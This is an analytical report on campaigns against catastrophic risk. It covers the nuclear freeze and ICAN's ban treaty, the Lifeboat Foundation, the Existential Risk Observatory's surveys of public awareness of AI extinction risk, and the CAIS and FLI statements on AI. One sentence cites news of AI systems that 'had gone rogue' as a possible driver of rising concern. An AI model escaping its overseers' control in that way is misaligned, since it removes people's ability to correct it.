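IPPNW grew alongside a far larger protest movement. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. That month the American disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups already wanted the United States to stop on its own. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both sides. Including the Soviet Union was another way to deal with distrust of the Russians. To look mainstream, the organisers chose St Louis over the East Coast for their headquarters.

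The movement peaked in 1982 and 1983. Nearly a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* calls the march the largest political rally in American history up to that point. Campaigners collected more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent. In October 1983, about half a million people marched in The Hague against the new missiles.

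Ronald Reagan's officials organised a campaign against the nuclear freeze movement. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start it, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Reagan beat them easily. Many Americans evidently liked the freeze but voted on other issues, so a figure like 72 percent support is weak evidence of how much a cause matters to people.

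According to an account of the freeze published by Macmillan, politicians found it easy to absorb the movement's language and concede little of substance because it had no militant wing. This is an argument for a positive radical flank effect, but the European movement fits it poorly. That movement had a disruptive wing, including the women who camped outside the Greenham Common air base in England and repeatedly blockaded it, and the missiles still arrived there in November 1983.

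### Why support fell

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of their missiles, including those NATO had just installed. Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit. In autumn 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might offer the Soviets the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his new policy had absorbed the demands of physicians' and scientists' movements, among others.

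Lown also claimed credit for a change in Reagan's language. In 1983 Reagan told IPPNW's congress in a message that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and Lown believed the White House had first tried out this line on the doctors. But Reagan had already said it on the radio in April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution. If protest changed his language, the freeze campaign probably deserves more of the credit than IPPNW. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and good reason to spend less on weapons. The protests gave Reagan a political reason to negotiate, but he made no progress until the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted the same thing.

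The success of the 1963 test ban, and then the Vietnam War, weakened the campaign against testing, according to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*. By the early 1970s the movement was dormant, Wittner (2003) writes in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement*. The effect of success was less clear in the 1980s. The American freeze campaign began to shrink after 1983, when the press lost interest, and in 1987 it merged with SANE, the older group against testing. IPPNW was still growing after the INF Treaty and had over 200,000 members in 61 countries by late 1988.

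IPPNW itself declined when the Cold War ended. In 1991 the superpowers agreed to cut their long-range weapons as well, and the Soviet Union, home to nearly half of IPPNW's members in 1985, broke up. In recent years IPPNW has put its membership in the tens of thousands. Lown told Spencer in 1994 that "fear and dread" had once driven members to organise a congress every year, but that they could no longer manage one every three years. The superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads, but few people now expected anyone to fire them. According to the Wilson Center's summary of his view, Wittner thinks the movement rose and fell with the crises people perceived throughout the Cold War.

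### From doctors to diplomats

A 2005 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Under the treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers had promised to pursue disarmament. Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician who had been co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), suggested copying the campaign against landmines, which had won a treaty in 1997 by working with willing governments without waiting for the United States, Russia or China. IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007.

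ICAN kept the federal structure but dropped the restriction to one profession. According to IPPNW, it now has hundreds of partner organisations in more than 100 countries, with IPPNW as the lead medical partner. These partners gave the campaign local advocates even in small states, whose votes count as much at the United Nations as those of large ones.

The campaigners also changed what diplomats talked about. Countries without nuclear weapons had little standing in arguments about deterrence, but fallout and famine would cross borders, so every government had a reason to ask what nuclear war would do to its people. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on that question in 2013 and 2014, and Norway's government helped to fund ICAN. Medical journal editors recall in *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* that the Red Cross, the World Medical Association and the International Council of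 Nurses presented evidence before and during the treaty negotiations. The Red Cross warned that no relief effort could cope with the casualties, as Lown's group had concluded about Boston half a century earlier.

The UN General Assembly voted in December 2016 to start negotiations, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017. Only the Netherlands voted against it, because the nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. ICAN won the Peace Prize that autumn, and the treaty came into force in January 2021. Austria, Mexico and other governments did the formal diplomacy, and some had wanted disarmament long before ICAN existed. But for decades they had pursued it mainly in forums where the nuclear powers could block them, and ICAN helped persuade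 them to go ahead without those powers.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

The treaty has 75 states parties, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it, according to a UN News report carried in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the countries that rely on American nuclear protection, including the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, have not joined either.

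Critics object that the ban treaty binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly said in November 2026 that the total was likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired that February.

ICAN replies that a ban can influence countries that never sign it, because owners find a weapon harder to justify, pay for and eventually keep once most of the world treats it as illegitimate. ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, says there is "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". The treaty's members adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). They also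 agreed to set up a system to help victims of nuclear weapons and tests, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that stigma has an effect. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its investments in companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2020 the United States urged governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, which suggests it thought the treaty could harm its interests. But no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the treaty. The landmine ban, which ICAN took as its model, has also proved fragile. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia.

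Stigma also puts the most pressure on governments whose citizens can read the arguments, march and vote, and very little on the governments of Russia, China or North Korea. Lown faced the same difficulty in 1980 and responded by recruiting the Soviet leader's doctor. ICAN has no publicly known ally of that kind in Moscow or Beijing.

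## The Lifeboat Foundation and the Existential Risk Observatory

Two groups much smaller than the anti-nuclear organisations set out to warn people about extinction from any cause, not just one kind of weapon. Eric Klien, an American internet entrepreneur, started the Lifeboat Foundation in Nevada in 2002, and a few people in the Netherlands started the Existential Risk Observatory in 2021. Lifeboat has gathered the names of more than 3,000 advisers, including several laureates, but has achieved little else that outsiders can check. The Observatory has fewer famous names, but it has tried to measure whether warnings about extinction reach people and change their minds.

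### A group that worried about everything

Klien set up Lifeboat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His libertarian politics had already inspired him to try to found an independent floating city in the Caribbean. In October 2005 he sold his web hosting company to work on the foundation full-time, according to his biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*.

The dangers listed in the Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* include engineered viruses, AI, asteroids, nuclear weapons, antimatter bombs and accidents at particle accelerators. Nanotechnology gets the most space, especially "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves and consume all life on Earth. Lifeboat thinks slowing a dangerous technology is usually not feasible, so people must develop defences faster. It wants a $100 billion programme against viruses and a "NanoShield" of machines that would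 detect and stop hostile ones. If those defences failed, colonies in space would keep humanity going. Lifeboat concedes that the shield's owners could use it to oppress everyone else, and that a software bug could make the shield itself destructive.

Some of the group's forecasts are out of date. It still says on the same page that nanotechnology capable of starting a ruinous arms race may arrive "by 2020, or perhaps even sooner". It also offers members a $200,000 discount on trips to the International Space Station.

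Early criticism of Lifeboat came from people who liked nanotechnology and space travel. Salsbury, in *Lifeboat Foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, supported the idea of space arks but objected to a passage that said grey goo would inevitably come and end life. He doubted that frightening people was a productive way to interest them in space. Lifeboat has since softened the passage to say that engineers could easily design machines that would not run amok, and that the foundation worries more about someone deliberately releasing destructive ones.

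### How Klien found three thousand advisers

Klien recruited members by email. In October 2005 he invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join the scientific advisory board, which already included the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The novelist Robert Sawyer joined a few months later. In *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006), Sawyer wrote that he was delighted to be in the company of "two -- count 'em, two" Nobel laureates, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the economist Clive Granger. Each well-known member made the next invitation more attractive, and nobody needed to know Klien personally.

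The boards grew quickly. By September 2006 they had 200 members in 23 sub-boards, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation assembles 200 experts to deal with future existential risks* (2006). The foundation announced its 500th member in January 2008 (Lifeboat Foundation, 2008) and its 1,600th, the mathematician and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in 2011 (Lifeboat Foundation, 2011). Both press releases also named laureates who were already on the boards. Universities sometimes helped with the publicity. The University of Gothenburg, for example, announced in *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation* that one of its philosophers would serve alongside Peter Singer of Princeton.

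Klien's biography names five laureates: the playwright Wole Soyinka, the molecular biologist Richard Roberts, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and the economists Granger and Eric Maskin. Kahneman, who won the economics prize, and Granger have died, and Lifeboat now lists them on a memorial board. Wilczek is no longer named. He was already missing from the list of laureates by October 2007, when the Lifeboat Foundation (2007) welcomed Maskin as a colleague of Granger and Soyinka. Maskin had won his prize less than two weeks earlier, and the press release's summary gave his name as "Eric S. Martin".

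Only one of Lifeboat's five laureates, Roberts, won a prize in a natural science. The laureates are eminent, but few have any special knowledge of viruses, asteroids or self-copying machines, so the list mainly shows what Tilly called worthiness.

### What a listing commits a scientist to

Being listed on a Lifeboat board commits a scientist to very little. The listing doesn't show which of the foundation's many proposals the adviser supports, or whether the adviser has read them. The people who signed Russell's and Pauling's appeals at least endorsed a particular text.

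The Lifeboat Foundation says in *Advisory Boards* that its advisers act as well as talk, and that they have written reports and books, drafted proposals for government agencies, given money, organised events, judged contests and advised on web design. Some surely have, but the group doesn't say how many of the 3,000 did. As of late November 2025, its mailing list for all the boards held just 40 conversations, the oldest from 2019 or before. Most began with a member advertising a talk, a book or a conference, and one message advertised 15 percent off flights to a longevity summit. Individual boards have their own lists, so this count understates the activity, but the shared list is still very quiet for a think tank of that size.

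Lifeboat also selected its advisers loosely. One of them, who called himself Donald Heathfield, was among ten people the FBI arrested as Russian sleeper agents in June 2010. He pleaded guilty within days and went to Russia in a prisoner exchange. Cohen (2010), in *Spies Like Us—Or Not*, joked that Americans might not have much to fear if this was how Russia planned to infiltrate their society. The episode was harmless, but it would have deeply embarrassed the organisers of Pugwash.

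In *Missing the boat*, Aaronson (2005) explained why he had declined an invitation from the Lifeboat Foundation. He distrusted predictions that resembled science fiction, and he thought the risk of grey goo was small. Climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation seemed more pressing to him. He also doubted that anyone could tell whether a precaution against such an unlikely event would help. As an example, he suggested that a space ark might alert hostile aliens to our existence, and that humanity might then need grey goo to fight them off. He didn't think this was likely, but he couldn't say whether it was more or less likely than the disasters Lifeboat had in mind.

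This last objection applies to far more than space arks. Any group that asks for action against a danger nobody has seen must show that the action will make things better. The objection is weaker against calls for more research, and much weaker for dangers that scientists can already study, such as asteroids or engineered viruses.

### The founder and the record

Critics have also objected to Klien's politics and associates. In 2007 Pamela Geller, an American blogger known for campaigning against Islam, published a guest post under his name. It described a "Religion of Science" that might one day destroy humanity, and called for space colonies so that some people would survive. One version also described the foundation's praise for scientific progress as a "Trojan Horse", meant to attract resources from people who hold that religion. Another version lacks this passage, and some readers have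 doubted that he wrote it. If he did, he misled the scientists on his boards about what they were joining.

Geller was a member of Lifeboat too. Harry Bentham, who sat on its futurist board, complained on Beliefnet, a website about religion, that her membership damaged the group's credibility and that Lifeboat "hasn't actually produced any useful research". He wasn't ready to resign, though, because he had met useful people through it and belonged to other groups he disagreed with. His case shows that outsiders can't take a person's listing as a board member as an endorsement of the organisation.

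Lifeboat's blog caused another problem when some contributors claimed that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The foundation attached a disclaimer to one such post, saying that the post reflected neither its own views nor those of scientists in general. Nerlich (2011), a member of the space settlement board, answered the contributors on the same blog in *Eminent physicists who dismiss LHC conspiracy theories*, quoting the Russian physics laureate Vitaly Ginzburg, who had called the idea "rubbish". Lifeboat published the rebuttal, but it also associated its distinguished advisers with a scare that physicists had rejected.

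The Lifeboat Foundation was always short of money. Cohen found that it had received only about 140,000 dollars from 2004 to 2008, or some 28,000 dollars a year, while it was proposing asteroid shields and a self-sustaining space colony. It has published books, given an annual award and helped to pay for school experiments on a high-altitude glider. It also sells memberships, and tells prospective members that larger numbers give it "more muscle" with lawmakers and the press. It is hard to find a law or treaty that the foundation has influenced. In January 2026 it was advertising for a headquarters supervisor, whom its president would train near Austin, Texas.

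In Lifeboat's defence, it was early to discuss extinction from new technology. Very few organisations existed to do so in 2002, and Lifeboat introduced the idea to thousands of educated people. Lifeboat's FAQ also recommends the work of the Singularity Institute, then an obscure non-profit worried about AI. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the best-known organisations to warn of extinction from superintelligence. But MIRI recruited its own supporters and donors, and would probably have become known without Lifeboat.

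### Two articles in Dutch newspapers

The Existential Risk Observatory began with a narrower plan to get articles about existential risk into leading newspapers, hoping that an informed public would bring more research money, talent and political attention. Many effective altruists avoided the press because they feared that journalists would misquote them. Opinion articles avoided this problem because the group could write the text itself, and they left room for some nuance.

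Its method was practical enough for others to copy. The founders set up a legal foundation and a website, recruited academics as co-authors, hired a freelance publicist with experience in journalism, and sent articles to editors until someone accepted them. They also held a conference with academics, the head of a climate charity and an anti-nuclear activist, and arranged drinks where journalists could meet people working on these risks. They came to think most persuasion happened at these events, where opinion leaders heard the same message from several people they respected.

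The Existential Risk Observatory's first target was to increase the number of Dutch newspaper articles on human extinction by 25 percent. In 2021 it counted seven articles in the national press that it had no part in. It added two, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*, and reported a rise of 29 percent. The calculation is correct, but the baseline was so low that any group could have met the target with two articles.

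The claim about readers is more doubtful. The two papers said they had about 1.2 million readers between them, and the Observatory cited research in which 15 to 20 percent of people who read an opinion article changed their view, about half of them permanently or for a long time. These figures would mean around 100,000 lasting changes of mind. The true number must be much smaller, because most people who buy a newspaper don't read every opinion article in it, while participants in an experiment have to read the one they get.

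At first, the founders did most of the work and supplied most of the money. In 2022 they won a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mainly to projects on existential risk. So the Observatory came to depend on the same small circle of donors that funds much of the field, though it was trying to reach people far outside the field.

The Observatory also turned towards AI. Its early social media advertisements, which reached about 300,000 people, tested warnings about AI, climate change and pandemics. By 2022 it was writing articles mainly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and asking the Dutch government to fund research on making such AI safe. In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the group began surveying Americans about extinction, focusing on how many mentioned AI.

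### From 7 to 34 percent

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) describes a survey that measures awareness in the strict sense, without mentioning AI in the question. The survey asks respondents to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years."

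The group counted people as aware if they listed AI anywhere among their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" also counted, but "technology" did not. It recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and accepted only adults living in the United States who were fluent in English. It gives the sample size as 300, although the Existential Risk Observatory had 350 participants in its April 2023 study.

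The share who named AI was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent by late August 2026. The group's own report mistakenly described the first rise, from 6.9 to 12.3 percent, as growth of 178 percent instead of 78 percent.

Chance alone can shift the results of samples this small. The usual margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 34 percent of 300 people, this is about 5 points either way, so the true figure in the population could plausibly be as low as 29 or as high as 39 percent. The margin for 24 percent is also about 5 points.

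The difference between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey alone, because chance affects both. This margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 7 points here. The latest rise was 10 points, so it is probably real, though its true size could be from about 3 to 17 points. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred pairs of surveys. The rise from 12 to 15 percent could easily be due to chance.

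The Observatory also thinks the rise is speeding up, although it calls this more speculative. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and then by about 1.25 points a month. But the difference between those rates, 0.8 points a month, has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so these surveys can't establish that the rise is accelerating.

All these calculations treat Prolific's users as a random sample of Americans, which they aren't. People who fill in online surveys for money probably spend more time with computers than most, and may hear more about AI. This affects the trend less than the level, provided that the same sort of people used Prolific in 2022 and 2026. Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, calls the method rough and says that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. He wrote that neither the 24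 percent nor the 34 percent figure was very meaningful alone. The title of the second report still refers to "34% of the US public" without this qualification.

"Awareness" is also a slightly misleading name for what the question measures, which is whether AI is among the first dangers people think of and believe in. This is arguably what a campaign group should want to know. But someone who knows the case for extinction from AI and rejects it will list other events and count as unaware. So will someone who worries about AI but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely.

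Nobody knows why the number rose. Barten suspects the causes were faster progress in AI and a summer of news stories about AI systems that had gone rogue. Campaigners may have contributed, but so may films, the companies' own warnings or people's use of much better chatbots. The surveys had no comparison group that missed the news, so the Observatory can't take credit for the rise, and it doesn't claim to.

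### Do the warnings persuade?

The Observatory has run experiments to test whether articles and videos change how people think about extinction. The first round, in December 2022, consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each, with American and Dutch participants. They answered questions about extinction, which included ranking three events that could cause it, before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger from AI. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as higher if AI entered their list or moved up it. By this measure, awareness rose in 26 to 64 percent of participants, depending on the article or video, and in 40 percent on average. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

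The experiments had no control group. Some participants should have read about an unrelated subject before answering the questions again, since being asked twice is sometimes enough to change a person's answer. Participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to find. People who had just read about extinction from AI would naturally think of it when asked, a minute later, to name possible causes of extinction. The 40 percent figure is clear evidence that they took in the message, but much less clear evidence that they believed it.

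The Observatory also did not check whether the effect lasted. It relied on the earlier research in which about half the effect of an opinion article persisted, but that research dealt with other subjects. A campaign needs people to remember its message when they next vote or a politician asks for their opinion, so the researchers should have asked the questions again some weeks later.

A second round, in April 2023, compared seven articles and videos. Awareness rose in 52 percent of those who read *The Economist* and in about 30 percent of those who saw Fox News. More than 80 percent of *The Economist*'s readers had some trust in their source, compared with 55 to 62 percent of the Fox News groups, and the Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. This is plausible, but the items also differed in length, argument and the people who appeared in them. With 50 people in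 each group, the margin of error for a result near 50 percent is about 14 points, so most of the differences between outlets mean little. The Observatory also reported that an article in *Time* by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was among the two least effective at raising people's estimates of the danger. Its readers' average estimate rose by about 4 points, compared with 11 for another *Time* article, by the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

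Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

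The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, and this was a move of only one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most participants (61 percent) didn't change their answer, while 29 people raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

This audience was also worried before the talk began, and people who attend an evening talk with that title are not typical of the public. The audience's median answer was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' question did not assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

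The most useful result is that, of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. If this holds elsewhere, campaigners gain more by speaking to newcomers than to people who already follow the debate. But 15 people is a very small sample, and there was no comparison talk with a different message. The two authors were also the speaker and the moderator, and they acknowledge that people who had just heard the case may have felt some pressure to report more worry.

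### Extinction or jobs

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that groups like the Observatory are using the wrong message. They agree that AI could cause human extinction, but think saying so will not build a movement. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

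Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, with children close behind. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. Each theme had three messages, so the results don't depend on a single slogan, but three is a small sample of the ways to describe extinction.

The paper offers three explanations. People become defensive when reminded of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have not tested them on warnings about AI. They also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the much-publicised 2023 statement on AI risk.

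Their ranking shows which of the 18 messages people preferred, but it doesn't measure how persuasive each one was. The lowest-ranked message may still persuade many people, and a message could rank first without persuading anyone. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but participants only had to choose a sentence on a screen, which is far easier. The focus groups gave another reason for caution, because people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

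These findings are compatible with those of the Observatory and the Harvard event. An article can convince someone that AI might kill everyone without making them do anything about it. The Observatory measured beliefs, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured which appeal people found strongest, but none of these studies counted letters, donations or hours of volunteering. A better test would be to send similar people either a message about extinction, one about jobs or none, and see who was still active a few months later.

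The older campaigns partly support Trippenbach and colleagues, since the tests on children's milk teeth and Lown's Boston study both made the danger feel close. But Lown made the catastrophe itself concrete rather than switching to a smaller danger. That is harder to do with superintelligence because nobody knows how it would kill people. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved its audience because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

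The rise to 34 percent counts against the more pessimistic part of their argument. In November 2025, they saw no strong evidence that public concern about existential risk was growing, but the Observatory's next two surveys both found more people naming AI than before. The surveys don't show that those people would join a campaign, but they suggest that a reluctance to think about death hasn't kept the idea from spreading.

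A different objection to the message came from a reader of the Observatory's first published experiments, who disliked measuring success by how many people had acquired a new nightmare. The group replied that people have a right to know, and that nobody wishes they had never heard about climate change. That answer is reasonable if the danger is real, but it doesn't help someone who hears the warning and can do nothing about it.

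The case for talking about jobs and children also depends on how governments would respond. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over such harms will lead to safety tests, outside audits and legal liability for AI companies, and that these measures will also help prevent catastrophes. PauseAI, which wants a pause because of extinction risk, has also campaigned on jobs. But a government could respond to worried parents with age limits on chatbots, or to worried workers with retraining, and leave the companies free to build superintelligence, much as the 1963 nuclear test ban calmed the public without ending the arms race. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that governments could respond this way.

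## Expert statements on extinction risk from AI

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. More than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. By contrast, the scientists Russell and Pauling recruited for their appeals on nuclear weapons were not selling those weapons. Anyone organising a statement on AI has to decide whether to seek signatures from the people building AI, and how much to leave out of the text to get them.

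### A sentence short enough for rivals

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested a one-sentence statement because more people could agree on it than on a letter. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted to unite experts who shared a general fear but disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies. Signatories of the 22-word statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

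Hendrycks said that listing 30 possible measures would have diluted the message, and that people might object to small details in a longer text. Russell had this problem in 1955, when Muller and Joliot-Curie would sign his manifesto only with footnotes. The center's sentence had no details to dispute, but it also contained no specific proposal, so a signatory could want a treaty, a licensing system, more research grants or no new law at all.

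The organisers first showed the text to a few famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about AI's dangers. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. The text then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed it.

This order helped because the first people to sign take the largest risk. An engineer who might look eccentric signing alone looks sensible next to Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Common knowledge requires each expert to know that others are worried and to know that the others know it too, so the list had to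 be public. Hendrycks called the release a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their fears only in private.

The center also had a recent example of the problems unchecked signatures can cause. In March, the Future of Life Institute had released a letter calling for a pause, and an early version of its list of signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* also found Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule on the list, and the institute confirmed that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that people maliciously added false names after the letter leaked onto social media before its planned release. The institute had made this easy by displaying names before checking them.

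The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. It also published only names that it thought would add authority. This took time, and some supporters complained that people they had persuaded to sign were not on the list.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) grouped the signatories for journalists. It highlighted the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Members of the public could add their names through a form, but the center wanted to show what Tilly called worthiness, and a few hundred eminent signatories did that better than a hundred thousand unknown ones would have.

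Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the center more than five million dollars in 2022. Moskovitz also signed the statement.

### What the company heads gave up

Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance" about where to pause. Meyer observed in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) that the 22-word statement he later signed was hardly more nuanced, but that it left out the call for a pause. Meyer thought this was a large part of its appeal to company heads, who could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on it. Other critics suspected that the big companies wanted rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Altman had already said he favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models.

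Self-interest explains only some of the signatures. Most of the signatories were academics with no AI company to promote, and Hinton had given up a senior job at Google. The company heads may also have been sincere, since a person can believe a warning and still profit from giving it. But their signatures are almost no evidence of what they were willing to do about the risk, and all three companies went on to build far more powerful systems.

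People can also have selfish reasons for demanding a pause. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the March letter, had registered a new AI company, xAI, about three weeks before the letter was released. A halt to work on anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, might have given him time to catch up. The Future of Life Institute responded to a similar worry, that other countries would catch up during a pause, by saying that six months was too short for anyone to do that.

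### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute has asked for more than the Center for AI Safety did in 2023, and fewer company heads have signed its statements. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about 665 million dollars, so it doesn't depend on the industry or on small donations and can risk offending company heads.

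The institute's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw the text when they were asked to sign it. The signatories demanded that all AI companies stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies refused. They wanted the pause to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how to verify it. The institute later suggested limiting the computing power used to train a model.

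More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. They included the physicist John Hopfield, who won a Nobel Prize the following year. But no company paused, some signatories backed away from the letter, and few people at the leading companies signed it. Hinton didn't sign either. He told Reuters in May 2023 that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".

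The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released in September 2025, was a compromise between the two earlier texts. Three research groups in France and the United States organised it, and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI behaviours and uses, and to enforce the agreement. They suggested examples, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, but left governments to choose the limits.

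At its launch the call had more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. Besides Ressa, the laureates included Hinton and Giorgio Parisi in physics, Jennifer Doudna in chemistry, and Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz in economics. Some senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, but the heads of those companies did not.

A month later the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Hinton signed this time. The conditions are vague, because nobody has said how many scientists must agree or who would measure public support. Opponents could fairly call this an indefinite ban, and many of the signatories would probably support one.

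The institute also recruited signatories from outside science, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama; and Prince Harry. No head of a leading AI company signed at the launch. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000 signatures in the first days. The total passed 50,000 within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety, and the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 by June 2026. The institute now checks every published name by email, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review the list.

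Company leaders had been more willing to endorse a general text. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* includes the Asilomar Principles, a broad set of good intentions that the institute published in 2017 with the support of several company leaders. The institute's history suggests that these leaders will sign a statement about danger but not a demand that they stop.

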